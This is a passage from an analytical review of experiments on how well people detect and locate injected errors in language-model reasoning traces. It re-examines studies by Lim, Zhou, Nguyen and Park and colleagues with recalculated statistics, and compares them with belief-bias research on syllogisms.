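Students flagged 94% of errored traces but named the right step in only 63%. In the previous section's model, a reader who judges each step of a four-step trace independently would need a cutoff of about 1.8 and a d of about 3.3 for the errored step to match the students' hit and false-alarm rates. Such a reader would name the right step in about 93% of errored traces (own calculation), 30 percentage points more than the students did. Many students must therefore have learned that a trace was faulty without finding the wrong step.

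The design made that easy. Suppose a student first sees a clean solution to the pencil problem, which ends with 15 pencils per class, and then a Plan-and-Solve version that ends with 10. Both answers can't be right, so the student knows that at least one trace contains an error before checking any arithmetic. After three or four versions, the odd one out would be obvious. If the injected error didn't change the final answer, the student could still compare intermediate results. A total of 64 pencils in one version and 84 in another would also reveal where the error is.

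People rely on such comparisons when they can. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, asked 15 blind or low-vision people to pick out unreliable claims in a model's descriptions of images. Participants correctly identified 7 false claims in total with one description per image, and 42 with a list of nine. They gave inconsistency between the descriptions as the reason for 97 of the 101 claims they reported as unreliable. With the list, they also flagged 17 correct claims instead of 5, sometimes because only some of the descriptions mentioned a detail.

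Inconsistencies within a single response can have a similar effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on incorrect answers when the accompanying explanation contained inconsistencies. Someone who reads only one trace can still benefit from such inconsistencies, but has no second solution to compare it with.

The 94% hit rate is therefore probably too high an estimate for a person who reads a single trace. Because the order was random, each format sometimes came first, when the student had nothing to compare it with. Hit rates on those first traces would show how much comparison helped, but Lim and colleagues don't report results by position. The estimate would be rough, since it would rest on only 50 trials, fewer than half of which would contain an error if errors were spread evenly over the order.

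Comparison may not explain the whole gap. If later steps followed from the error, some students may have blamed one of them instead, as a reader of the pencil trace might blame 64 − 24 = 40. The same false premise can also appear twice in a Plan-and-Solve trace, in the plan and again in the calculation, so a reader could reasonably point to either.

### How firm is the difference in false alarms?

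Lim and colleagues emphasize that Least-to-Most had a false-alarm rate of 20.8% (5 of 24 clean trials), about 2.7 times the 7.7% (2 of 26) for zero-shot chain of thought. They report no significance test for the difference.

Fisher's exact test is suited to counts this small. Given seven false alarms in total, chance alone would divide them between the two formats at least this unevenly about 24% of the time (p = 0.24, own calculation), so the data are quite compatible with no difference. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 2% to 24% for zero-shot chain of thought and from 9% to 40% for Least-to-Most.

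The difference in false alarms is still not statistically significant when formats are combined. The direct-answer and zero-shot formats together had 5 false alarms in 50 clean trials (10%), while the three formats with plans, subquestions or templates had 14 in 73 (19%). The same test gives p = 0.21. The direction of the difference fits the paper's claim that structure leads readers to see errors that aren't there, but the experiment is too small to establish it.

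How large would the experiment need to be? Suppose that the true false-alarm rates are 8% and 20%, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A standard approximation gives the number of clean trials needed in each format:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 − 0.08)² ≈ 127

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the difference. The next two terms are the variances of the two rates, and the denominator is the squared difference between the rates. Slightly different versions of the formula give about 130. The experiment had about 25 per format, which gives it less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a true difference of this size. If each student again judged one trace per format and half of the traces were clean, the researchers would need about 260 students.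 Comparing each student's own answers across the two formats might require fewer, but that test could use only students who saw a clean trace in both.

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, warns that most typical human-rating experiments are too small to detect small differences between models.

The uneven distribution of errors across the benchmarks creates another problem, which more trials alone wouldn't fix. HotPotQA had no injected errors in four of the formats, including zero-shot, so all of its zero-shot traces were clean. If about a third of the students worked on HotPotQA, they supplied around 17 of the 26 clean zero-shot trials. They supplied fewer of the 24 clean Least-to-Most trials, because some of their traces in that format had errors. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% for zero-shot and 20.8% for Least-to-Most may therefore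 come from different mixtures of problems as well as different formats.

Separate results for each benchmark would show whether that happened. Lim and colleagues write that they report results in aggregate and by benchmark, but the paper contains only aggregate figures. It also doesn't give the number of students per benchmark, so the estimate of 17 assumes an even split.

This imbalance affects d' too. For four of the formats, the hit rate comes entirely from GSM8K and BBH, while the false-alarm rate comes partly from HotPotQA. The estimates are also imprecise. The direct-answer format has the highest d', at 2.9, but one more missed error would have lowered it to about 2.6, below that of zero-shot chain of thought. The d' values range from 2.2 to 2.9, and these differences don't justify ranking the formats.

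### How firm is the difference in localization?

The formats differed much more in how often students found the right step. When students named a step in a zero-shot trace that contained an error, they chose the right one in 21 of 22 cases, compared with 12 of 21 for Plan-and-Solve (Fisher's test, p = 0.004, own calculation). Across all trials with an error, they found the right step in 21 of 24 for zero-shot and 12 of 24 for Plan-and-Solve (p of about 0.01).

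These p-values are uncorrected. Six formats allow 15 pairwise comparisons, and the largest gaps will often look impressive by chance. A Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by 15, which raises 0.004 to about 0.06. The contrast between zero-shot chain of thought and Buffer of Thoughts, where students named the right step in 12 of 23 cases, has an uncorrected p-value of 0.002 and stays below 0.05 after correction.

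Both tests treat every answer as independent, but there were only six errored zero-shot traces and six errored Plan-and-Solve traces, each read by about four students on average. In Plan-and-Solve, students named the wrong step nine times. Eight of those answers could have come from two traces, if each had a confusing error that led all its readers to the same wrong step. The difference might then have more to do with those two traces than with plans in general. The paper doesn't provide results for each trace, which would show whether the wrong answers were concentrated in a few traces.

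Even if the difference is real, it may be smaller than the gap between the percentages. According to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), an analysis of experiments in language processing, many of the significant differences found in small experiments will be exaggerated. A small experiment can produce a significant result only when the observed gap happens to be large.

Students located errors well in two of the six formats, zero-shot chain of thought and the highly structured Least-to-Most. When they named a step, they chose the wrong one only once with zero-shot chain of thought and twice with Least-to-Most. They located only 58% of the errors in the direct-answer format, which has the least imposed structure, so the results don't divide neatly into plain and structured formats. Zhou and colleagues found plain text to be the worst of the four displays they compared, so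 the advantage of plain text here may not hold against other kinds of structure.

Each format also had its own prompt. For GSM8K, the self-consistency prompt included eight worked examples, while the zero-shot prompt had none. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length, wording and detail may come from the prompts rather than the formats. They also injected errors into each version separately, so the errors in two versions of the same problem may not have been equally noticeable.

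Length could especially affect false alarms. In the model from the previous section, going from four steps to ten raises the false-alarm rate by almost as much as the gap between zero-shot chain of thought and Least-to-Most. The average lengths of the formats here probably differed by fewer than six steps, since the overall average was 3.8, but the paper gives no average for each format. An experiment could separate the effects of length and format by arranging the same sentences, with the same error, as a plan, a set of subquestions or plain steps.

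### Naming the type of error

Students who found the right step often misclassified the error in it. In 43 of 109 such cases (39%), they chose the type that the researchers had recorded. Students identified both the right step and the right type in only 25% of all trials with an error.

The questionnaire offered six choices: an incorrect calculation, an incorrect assumption, an incorrect fact, rule or formula, a missing step, irrelevant reasoning, and "others". An injected premise counted as correctly classified if the student chose either the assumption or the fact, rule or formula. The results varied widely between formats:

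| Format | Right type, given the right step |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6/15 (40%) |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 10/21 (48%) |
| Self-consistency | 14/30 (47%) |
| Plan-and-Solve | 0/12 (0%) |
| Least-to-Most | 11/19 (58%) |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 2/12 (17%) |

The zero for Plan-and-Solve more likely came from students and researchers understanding the categories differently than from carelessness. All 12 students had found the right step, and even random choices of category would probably have produced a few matches. If a step in the pencil trace reads 6 × 16 = 96, the multiplication is correct and the researchers would call 16 a false premise. A student who knows that the step should read 6 × 14 = 84 could reasonably call it an incorrect calculation.

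The low scores for error type are therefore weak evidence that students failed to understand the errors. Asking them to correct the step would have been a better test, because someone who writes 6 × 14 = 84 has understood the mistake even if they give the wrong error type.

### Preference and performance

At the end, students chose the format they had found most helpful overall for evaluating AI outputs. The table shows those votes alongside overall localization.

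| Format | Votes for most helpful | Overall localization |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve | 13 | 50.0% |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 11 | 87.5% |
| Least-to-Most | 11 | 73.1% |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 7 | 44.4% |
| No difference | 5 | – |
| Direct answer | 3 | 57.7% |
| Self-consistency | 0 | 65.2% |

Plan-and-Solve got the most preference votes, although students located only half of its errors. Its lead was two votes out of 50, and the two formats tied for second were the ones in which students located errors best. Preference was therefore a poor guide to performance for some formats, but the votes don't show that people generally prefer the formats they check worst.

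Students also voted on narrower questions, where the paper's text doesn't match its figures. Lim and colleagues write that students rated Least-to-Most as the best format for detecting and locating errors, but zero-shot chain of thought received more votes for making incorrect steps easiest to detect, 16 to 9. Least-to-Most did lead on showing where the reasoning went wrong, by 13 votes to 10, and on encouraging critical evaluation, by 16 to 6. The students' votes on locating errors were reasonable, since Least-to-Most ranked second of the six formats in their actual performance.

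When asked about structure, students most often noticed a change of approach in Buffer of Thoughts, in 64% of responses, but they agreed least about which of its steps was most important. Their agreement was 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This low agreement may not explain why they located so few of its errors, because agreement was also low for Least-to-Most, at 0.19, and they located most of the errors there.

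Students rated from 1 to 5 how far they would rely on each trace when making a decision. Zero-shot chain of thought had the highest average, 4.04, followed by Plan-and-Solve at 3.88. Students were also least inclined to verify Plan-and-Solve traces, and Lim and colleagues see a risk in that combination of high trust and low willingness to check. But the format's average on the verification question was 2.64, where 2 means "I would probably verify it" and 3 means "I am not sure", so students still leaned towards checking. The trust questions also used a separate problem whose traces had no injected errors, so relying on them was reasonable. Only ratings of traces with errors could show whether a format leads people to trust reasoning that they shouldn't.

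## An experiment comparing plain text with interactive displays

In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, students located errors best in plain step-by-step reasoning, but Zhou and colleagues ran a larger experiment and found plain text the worst of four displays. They released their paper in October 2025 and presented it in March 2026 at IUI, a conference on intelligent user interfaces. The experiment provides fairly strong evidence that the other three displays helped people catch and locate injected errors, but almost no information about false alarms, because each participant saw only one clean solution.

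### The four displays

All four displays showed solutions to GSM8K problems:

- **Plain text:** the problem, the reasoning in successive paragraphs, and the answer.
- **Stepwise text:** the same reasoning in separate blocks, which appear one at a time.
- **Pseudo-code:** each step as a line resembling program code, beside a panel that lists the current value of each quantity.
- **Graph:** each quantity as a box, with lines between boxes for the operations that connect them. For the pencil problem, the boxes for 6 and 14 would both lead to a box for 84.

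The last three are interactive. They place the problem on the left and the reasoning on the right, add a short summary of the quantities given in the problem, and use the same colour for a quantity wherever it appears. Readers can move backwards and forwards through the reasoning with playback buttons.

Zhou and colleagues wanted the displays to differ only in presentation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model, first tagged the facts, steps, formulas and calculations in each solution, along with the wrong step if there was one. A language model then fitted the tagged content into a fixed template for each display. With 500 solutions and four displays, this produced 2,000 pages in advance. Each solution had four to seven steps, because errors in shorter ones might be trivial to find and longer ones might overburden participants.

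### Nine types of error

Of the 500 solutions, 50 were correct and 450 contained an injected error, 50 for each of nine types. An early version of the paper credits the nine types to Kamoi and colleagues, but the types match the list that Li and colleagues drew up for testing language models. The examples in the table are invented, and most use the pencil problem.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
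|---|---|---|
| Calculation | The arithmetic is wrong | 6 × 14 = 64 |
| Counting | The solution miscounts something | "Monday to Friday is four days" |
| Context value | A value differs from the one in the problem | 16 pencils per box |
| Hallucination | The solution adds an invented statement that contradicts the problem | "A parent donates 10 more pencils" |
| Unit conversion | A conversion is wrong | "84 pencils is 8 dozen" |
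| Operator | One operation replaces another | 84 + 24 = 108 |
| Formula confusion | The formula doesn't suit the situation | Using the perimeter formula to find an area |
| Missing step | The solution omits a necessary step | 84 ÷ 4 = 21, without subtracting the office's 24 |
| Contradictory step | A step conflicts with an earlier one | Step 2 ends with 84 pencils and step 3 starts with 80 |

Li and colleagues produced their labelled errors by giving GPT-4 correct solutions and a set of rules for each error type. They told it to rewrite each solution to contain one error of one type in one step. For each type, they made 100 solutions from GSM8K and 100 from MathQA, another collection of math problems. Three people examined 180 of the 1,800 solutions and judged that 92.5% followed the rules exactly. If the errors in the display experiment were of the same quality, each participant would have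 seen an average of about 0.7 solutions that broke the rules, for example by containing a second error.

Some types of error make it harder to define which step is wrong. When a step is missing, such as subtracting the office's pencils, a reader who notices the gap might name either the step before it or the step after it. When two steps contradict each other, the reader has to decide which one is at fault.

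Some types of error are also harder to detect than others, at least for language models. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 detected 68% of the calculation errors but at least 93% of every other type.

### What the participants did

Zhou and colleagues recruited 129 undergraduates through class announcements at two US universities and randomly assigned each to one display. Each student judged ten solutions in a classroom. Nine each had a different type of error, and one had no error. Students marked each solution "correct" or "incorrect" and, if they chose "incorrect", typed the number of the wrong step. They had no time limit but couldn't change an answer after submitting it.

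The researchers excluded four students who averaged less than 20 seconds or more than 400 seconds per solution, judging that they had probably guessed or become distracted. That left 125 students, or about 31 per display.

All the students had taken mathematics beyond high school, while GSM8K problems are meant for children. Zhou and colleagues defend this choice by comparing their participants to programmers reviewing someone else's code, who normally understand the material. The results may not apply to pupils still learning to solve such problems, or to adults checking reasoning in an unfamiliar subject.

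### Accuracy, localization and time

The table gives the average results. The p-values and effect sizes (r) compare each interactive display with plain text.

| Display | Correct judgements | Compared with plain text | Wrong step identified | Compared with plain text | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | – | 66.1% | – | 64.7 s |
| Stepwise text | 80.6% | p = 0.047, r = 0.32 | 79.3% | p = 0.045 | 59.5 s |
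| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | p = 0.023, r = 0.38 | 80.1% | p = 0.021 | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | p = 0.003, r = 0.51 | 85.2% | p < 0.001 | 57.9 s |

The comparisons are Mann–Whitney tests, which rank participants by score and check whether one group tends to rank higher. Zhou and colleagues state that they corrected the p-values for multiple comparisons. If every graph reader is paired with every plain-text reader, r is close to the share of pairs in which the graph reader scored higher minus the share in which the plain-text reader did (own calculation). On that reading, an r of 0.51 means a randomly chosen graph reader would outscore a randomly chosen plain-text reader about 75% of the time, counting ties as half. For stepwise text, the figure is 66%.

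The evidence is strongest for the graph, while the result for stepwise text is only just significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The three interactive displays did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy, so the experiment doesn't establish that the graph is the best of them. No two displays differed significantly in time either. The largest difference was about 7 seconds, and the times within each display had a standard deviation of around 40 seconds.

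Zhou and colleagues also compared the displays for each type of error and found no significant differences. They conclude that the interactive displays help with errors in general rather than with particular types. But each participant saw only one error of each type, which leaves about 31 answers per type for each display. If the true accuracies were 73.5% for plain text and 85.6% for the graph, a comparison of this size would detect the difference only about one time in five (own calculation). The interactive displays might therefore help with all nine types or only some.

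### Errors in the reported statistics

Before comparing pairs of displays, Zhou and colleagues used a Kruskal–Wallis test to check for any difference among all four. Its statistic, H, grows as the groups' average ranks move further apart. The paper reports H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004 for accuracy, and the same values for wrong-step identification and for time. Three sets of measurements would almost never produce the same H to two decimal places, so at least two of the results are probably copying mistakes. The later version, prepared for IUI, still has the same value for all three.

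The value for time is the least plausible, because the average times are so close together. The paper also gives a Mann–Whitney U of 300.8 for wrong-step identification with stepwise text, which is impossible as printed. U is the number of pairs in which one group has the higher value, with each tie counted as half, so it must be a whole number or end in .5.

These mistakes don't undermine the averages, and accuracy in locating the wrong step differed greatly between plain text and the graph. But the mistakes are a reason to be cautious about the p-values near 0.05, which anyone with the participants' answers could recalculate.

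### What one clean solution per person can't show

Each participant saw nine solutions with errors and one clean solution, so answering "incorrect" every time would have beaten the average score for every display. But this design let every participant see all nine error types in about ten minutes. Adding eight clean solutions would have balanced the two kinds but nearly doubled the session.

Although the paper's main accuracy figure combines errored and clean solutions, it still puts limits on the hit rate. If H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate, then

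accuracy = 0.9 × H + 0.1 × (1 − F)

For plain text, an accuracy of 73.5% implies a hit rate of 70.6% if readers passed every clean solution and 81.7% if they flagged every one. For the graph, the range is 84.0% to 95.1%. These ranges don't overlap, so graph readers must have caught a larger share of errors than plain-text readers, however either group judged the clean solutions. The ranges for stepwise text (78.4% to 89.6%) and pseudo-code (80.6% to 91.7%) overlap with the plain-text range.

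The graph could have raised accuracy just by making readers more willing to flag errors, without helping them check the steps. Suppose, as in the earlier model, that readers judge each step separately. Suppose also that the solutions have five steps and that plain-text readers had a hit rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 13%, which together give their observed accuracy. If these readers only lowered their cutoff for flagging a step, they would match the graph group's 85.6% accuracy with a hit rate of about 87% and a false-alarm rate of about 32% (own calculation).

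With 31 clean trials per display, those rates would mean about 4 false alarms for plain text and 10 for the graph. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.13 for these counts, so even a large rise in false alarms could easily have failed to reach statistical significance in this experiment.

The localization results are better evidence that the graph helped people check the reasoning. In the same model, lowering the cutoff for flagging raises overall localization from about 67% to 79%, because readers correctly locate some errors they would otherwise have left unflagged. Graph readers reached 85.2%. This comparison assumes that the paper's figures are shares of all errored solutions, but the description of the measure also fits conditional localization. Greater readiness to flag would normally lower conditional localization, since the extra flags would rest on weaker evidence. The reported figure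 instead rose by 19 percentage points.

### Which features helped

The three interactive displays share several features that plain text lacks, so the improvement may not come from the graph or the pseudo-code itself. For example, all three include a summary of the quantities given in the problem, which makes it easy to notice that a solution uses 16 pencils per box instead of 14. A reader of plain text has to go back to the problem and find the number. Adding the same summary to plain text might give much of the benefit.

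Participants' ratings don't establish which features mattered. In the graph group, 97% gave a neutral or positive rating to seeing one step at a time, compared with 82% in the stepwise text group and 57% in the pseudo-code group. The pseudo-code display didn't hide the later steps, which may explain its low score. Each participant used only one display, so the ratings also don't show which one people would choose after trying several.

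### Highlighting and acceptance of wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues based their colour coding on earlier work on highlighting. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models mark the key facts in a question and then mark where the answer used them. On screen, each fact has the same colour in both places. In the pencil problem, "14 pencils in each box" might be green in the question, and the 14 in 6 × 14 would be green in the answer.

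The researchers tested these highlights on 63 undergraduate and graduate students, who each judged whether the final answers of ten responses were correct. The responces came from a pool of 120, half of them wrong, on arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions. The mistakes were the models' own rather than injected. Each student saw either only highlighted responses or only plain ones, and had up to two minutes per question. The plain versions were the same responses with the highlights removed.

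| | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Average time | 62.4 s | 47.3 s |

Highlights made students faster and more willing to accept answers, including wrong ones. If a rejection counts as a flag, the false-alarm rate fell from 21% to 16% and the hit rate from 72% to 55%. The criterion rose from 0.11 to 0.45, meaning that students became more reluctant to reject answers, and d' fell from 1.39 to 1.14, meaning that they became, if anything, slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (own calculations of both measures from the averages).

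The evidence is also stronger for the loss on wrong answers than for the gain on right ones. If the spreads in the paper are standard deviations across students and the two groups were about equal in size, the p-value is about 0.01 for the loss and about 0.4 for the gain (own calculation).

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve people's overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. Going by their averages, that is true only if fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. Even then, people would raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors, which is a poor tradeoff for anyone who checks answers to catch mistakes.

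*Evaluating the False Trust* (2026) reports that simply showing people reasoning traces had a similar effect, making them more likely to accept a model's answers whether or not the answers were correct. Of the forms of explanation tested, only the form that argued both for and against the answer made people better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

Differences between the tasks could explain why highlights made people miss more errors while the colour-coded displays of Zhou and colleagues helped people catch them. Students in the highlighting experiment only had to accept or reject a final answer under a time limit, so they could skim the coloured facts and move on. Participants in the display experiment had no time limit and had to name the wrong step, which would have discouraged skimming. The displays also had other useful features, so the colour might not have helped, or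 might even have done some harm that those features outweighed.

### Why the two format experiments disagree

"Structure" means different things in the two experiments. Zhou and colleagues changed the layout of the same reasoning, while Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 write a new solution for each format. A plan adds text for the reader to check, whereas a graph rearranges existing text, so readers could benefit from a clearer layout and still be confused by a plan.

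The two experiments also differ in what counts as "plain". Lim and colleagues displayed every format as a series of distinct steps, including zero-shot chain of thought. Zhou and colleagues' plain text wasn't divided this way, and adding the division was one of the changes that produced their stepwise display. The best format in Lim and colleagues' experiment may therefore have looked less like the worst display in Zhou and colleagues' experiment than the names suggest.

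Several features of the designs could have affected the results as well:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changes between formats | Layout, with some added aids | The text itself |
| Formats per person | One | Six, all for the same problem |
| Share of trials with an error | 90% | 43% |
| Errored trials in plain text | About 280 | 24 |
| Clean trials in plain text | About 31 | 26 |
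| Error types | Nine | Two |

If participants could compare six solutions to the same problem, hit rates would differ less between formats than they would for someone with a single solution. Participants who see mostly incorrect solutions may also become more willing to flag errors, and some displays might encourage this more than others.

The display experiment deserves more weight on locating the wrong step. It had over ten times as many plain-text trials with errors as Lim and colleagues' experiment, drawn from a pool of 450 altered solutions, so one or two confusing traces are very unlikely to have determined the result. Lim and colleagues had only six to nine traces with errors in each format. Neither experiment had enough error-free trials to rank the formats on false alarms.

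A decisive experiment would use the same sentences, the same number of steps and the same error at the same step in every display. It could change the layout without changing the wording, and separately add a plan or subquestions without changing the layout. To find out which aids matter, some participants would see plain text with only the summary or only the colours added. Each participant would see each problem only once, and half of the solutions would contain no errors. The researchers would report hits, false alarms and overall localization for every trace.

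Comparing false-alarm rates between displays would not require a much larger experiment. If each of the 125 participants in the display experiment had judged five clean solutions instead of one, each display would have had about 156 clean trials. Detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 8% and 20% takes about 127 trials per display, or somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be alike. Each participant would then see only five errors, but the researchers could still cover all nine error types by giving different participants different types.

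## Experiments that vary the conclusion and the tone

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied moral judgements, where readers can't calculate the answer but already have an opinion about it. In the experiments on formats and displays, readers could work out every answer for themselves. The study varied whether the reasoning contained an injected error, whether most people would accept its conclusion, and how confident the wording was.

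People flagged more of both the sound and the faulty traces when the conclusion was unpopular. Whether the flags show that people also checked the reasoning more carefully depends on how skill is calculated from them. Psychologists have argued over the same issue for years in research on how people judge logical arguments.

### Moral judgements about a picture and a text

Park and colleagues took 400 everyday situations from the MORALISE dataset. Each has an image, a short description and a label for whether the conduct is morally acceptable. The researchers treat these labels as the majority view rather than as objective truth. GPT-4 wrote step-by-step reasoning about each situation, ending in a verdict.

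Suppose that a picture shows a woman taking an umbrella from a stand in a café, and the text says that it belongs to another customer. (This example is invented.) A clean trace might describe the picture, note that the umbrella isn't hers, point out that its owner will have to walk home in the rain, and conclude that she acted wrongly. The researchers injected three types of error:

- **Omission:** the trace leaves out a necessary premise, such as the fact that the umbrella belongs to someone else.
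- **Contradiction:** one step conflicts with another, for example by calling the umbrella hers.
- **Hallucination:** the trace adds a detail that is in neither the picture nor the text, such as the owner shouting at her.

The verdict either matched the label or opposed it. Two verdicts and four kinds of trace made eight conditions, with a target of 100 people in each. The 800 participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each judged a single trace, so they couldn't compare versions of the same reasoning, as the students in Lim and colleagues' experiment could, or learn from earlier traces how common errors were.

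Participants were asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and answered yes or no. They also rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how far they would trust the system to make similar judgements without human review. They did not have to identify the faulty step, so a "yes" on a trace with an error counts as a hit even if the reader objected to a sound step or disagreed only with the verdict.

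### More hits and more false alarms

The d' values in the table compare each type of error with the clean traces that had the same kind of verdict (own calculation).

| Verdict | Trace | Flagged | d' | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the label | Clean | 4% | – | 5.86 | 4.45 |
| | Omission | 31% | 1.3 | 5.15 | 3.72 |
| | Contradiction | 55% | 1.9 | 4.62 | 3.10 |
| | Hallucination | 51% | 1.8 | 4.68 | 3.02 |
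| Opposes the label | Clean | 27% | – | 2.54 | 1.97 |
| | Omission | 48% | 0.6 | 2.81 | 1.98 |
| | Contradiction | 82% | 1.5 | 2.45 | 1.55 |
| | Hallucination | 78% | 1.4 | 2.07 | 1.43 |

When the verdict matched the label, readers missed about half of the contradictions and hallucinations and more than two-thirds of the omissions. The students in Lim and colleagues' experiment missed only 6% of errors, but they checked short calculations and factual answers and could compare six versions.

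Omissions were the hardest errors to detect with either verdict. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have thought the missing premise too obvious to mention. If the picture shows the umbrella's owner reaching for it, a trace that doesn't say whose it is may seem complete. Some of these "misses" may therefore be disagreements about what counts as an error.

An opposed verdict raised the average hit rate for the three types of error from 46% to 69% and the false-alarm rate from 4% to 27%. With about 100 people per condition, neither increase is plausibly due to chance. The criterion fell from 0.93, which indicates a reluctance to flag errors, to 0.05, which indicates almost no bias either way.

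Overall d' fell from 1.6 to 1.1. The 95% confidence interval for that drop runs from about 0 to 1.1 (own calculation), so the experiment doesn't firmly show that readers became worse at telling errored traces from clean ones, though by this measure they evidently didn't become much better. The matching-verdict figures also depend heavily on a few readers. Two more false alarms among the 100 readers of clean traces would have lowered each d' by about 0.2.

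### Does agreement reduce scrutiny?

Park and colleagues conclude that people who agree with a verdict examine the reasoning less. Their results show that trust depends on whether readers agree with the verdict. Readers gave flawed reasoning an average trust rating between 3.0 and 3.7 when they agreed with its verdict, and gave sound reasoning an average of 2.0 when they disagreed. Across all participants, agreement and trust had a correlation of 0.82.

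The evidence that agreement affects scrutiny is weaker. Flagging an error correlated with agreement at −0.29 overall, −0.15 among people who saw a matching verdict and −0.20 among those who saw an opposed one. These correlations would be negative even if agreement had no effect on scrutiny, because finding a contradiction gives people a reason to agree less with the conclusion. The correlations also combine clean and errored traces, and errored traces usually got more flags and lower agreement, which produces a negative correlation even if everyone reads equally carefully.

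The random assignment of verdicts gives better evidence, but its meaning depends on how flags arise. Signal detection theory assumes that the evidence of an error varies continuously. A threshold model instead assumes that a reader either notices the error or doesn't, and that those who don't notice it flag the trace as often as they would a clean one. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of errors that readers notice is then

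(H − F) / (1 − F)

The table applies both models to the same answers, along with the simple difference between the two rates.

| Measure (own calculations) | Matching verdict | Opposed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| d' | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | 42 points | 42 points |
| Errors noticed, in the threshold model | 43% | 58% |

Readers who saw an opposed verdict did somewhat worse on the first measure, equally well on the second and better on the third. The threshold model supports Park and colleagues' conclusion, except for omissions. The share of contradictions noticed rises from 53% with a matching verdict to 75% with an opposed one, while the share of omissions noticed barely changes, from 28% to 29%.

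Asking readers to name the faulty step would help distinguish between these accounts. If opposed verdicts make people check more carefully, many of the extra flags should fall on the injected error. If they only make people more willing to object, the extra flags should often fall on sound steps or on the verdict itself.

### When it is reasonable to flag a clean trace

The 27% false-alarm rate for opposed verdicts may include some good judgements. If an argument is valid and its premises are true, its conclusion must be true. Someone who is confident that taking the umbrella was wrong can therefore infer that a trace ending in "not morally wrong" has a false premise, a missing premise or a faulty inference, even if they can't identify it.

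Park and colleagues say the clean traces with opposed verdicts have a flipped judgement and sound reasoning. If they had changed only the verdict, the reasoning would no longer support it, and readers would be right to report a logical error. But readers flagged only 27% of these traces, compared with 82% of those with an injected contradiction, so GPT-4 probably wrote reasoning that led to the opposite verdict. Even then, an argument for taking the umbrella would have to leave out or play down the owner's interests, and a reader might reasonably call that an omission. The researchers report no independent check that the clean traces were free of errors.

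Counting such flags as false alarms understates readers' accuracy. If 16 of the 27 flags had identified real faults, and those traces no longer counted as clean, the false-alarm rate would be about 13% and overall d' would be the same for both verdicts (own calculation).

Relying on the verdict can also be sensible. In ordinary use, a trace that ends in a wrong answer is more likely to contain a faulty step, so a reader who doubts the answer should need less additional evidence before flagging an error. The experiment removed that relationship by injecting errors into three-quarters of the traces with each verdict, but participants had no way of knowing this. The low hit rate for matching verdicts is more worrying, because a reader who finds the conclusion acceptable has no such reason to suspect the steps.

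### Belief bias in judging logical arguments

Psychologists have long studied a similar effect with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. For example, "All birds have wings; all robins have wings; therefore, all robins are birds" is invalid, because having wings in common doesn't make robins birds. But people often judge arguments like this one valid because the conclusion is believable, a tendency called belief bias.

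According to the selective scrutiny explanation, people accept believable conclusions uncritically and reason more carefully about unbelievable ones. Park and colleagues interpret their results in essentially this way. The explanation dates from a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) gives the results of that experiment, and *The Neural Correlates of Belief Bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) gives results from a 2010 experiment that Rotello and Heit ran with a colleague. In the table, answering "invalid" counts as rejecting the argument, which corresponds to flagging a trace. The last two columns were calculated for this report.

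| Experiment and conclusion | Valid arguments rejected | Invalid arguments rejected | Difference | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983, believable | 8% | 8% | 0 points | 0 |
| 1983, unbelievable | 54% | 92% | 38 points | 1.3 |
| 2010, believable | 14% | 39% | 25 points | 0.8 |
| 2010, unbelievable | 32% | 68% | 36 points | 0.9 |

In the 1983 experiment, people couldn't distinguish valid from invalid arguments at all when the conclusion was believable, which fits selective scrutiny. In the 2010 experiment, the difference in rejection rates between valid and invalid arguments was also larger when the conclusion was unbelievable, but d' barely changed. Rotello and Heit therefore attribute the effect to a shift in criterion. Critics reanalysed the data with a threshold model and argued that believability affects more than the criterion. By the formula above, people in the 2010 experiment noticed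 29% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 53% of those with unbelievable ones.

Signal detection theory predicts that a plot of hits against false alarms, called an ROC, is curved, while threshold models predict straight lines. Researchers can trace its shape by asking people how confident they are in each answer. Trippas and colleagues combined 22 studies that did this, with 993 participants in total. They found that the simple version of signal detection theory, with two bell curves of equal width, describes the data adequately, and that believability has no general effect on people's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

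That result favours d' over the threshold formula, at least for syllogisms, which counts against the claim that agreement reduces scrutiny. But the effect of believability varied with people's reasoning ability, and Rotello and Heit cite work in which believability affected accuracy when participants had higher cognitive ability, the syllogisms were complex or there was no time limit. Capable people checking a complicated trace at their own pace are in a similar position, so selective scrutiny may affect them even if it has little effect on the average participant in a syllogism experiment.

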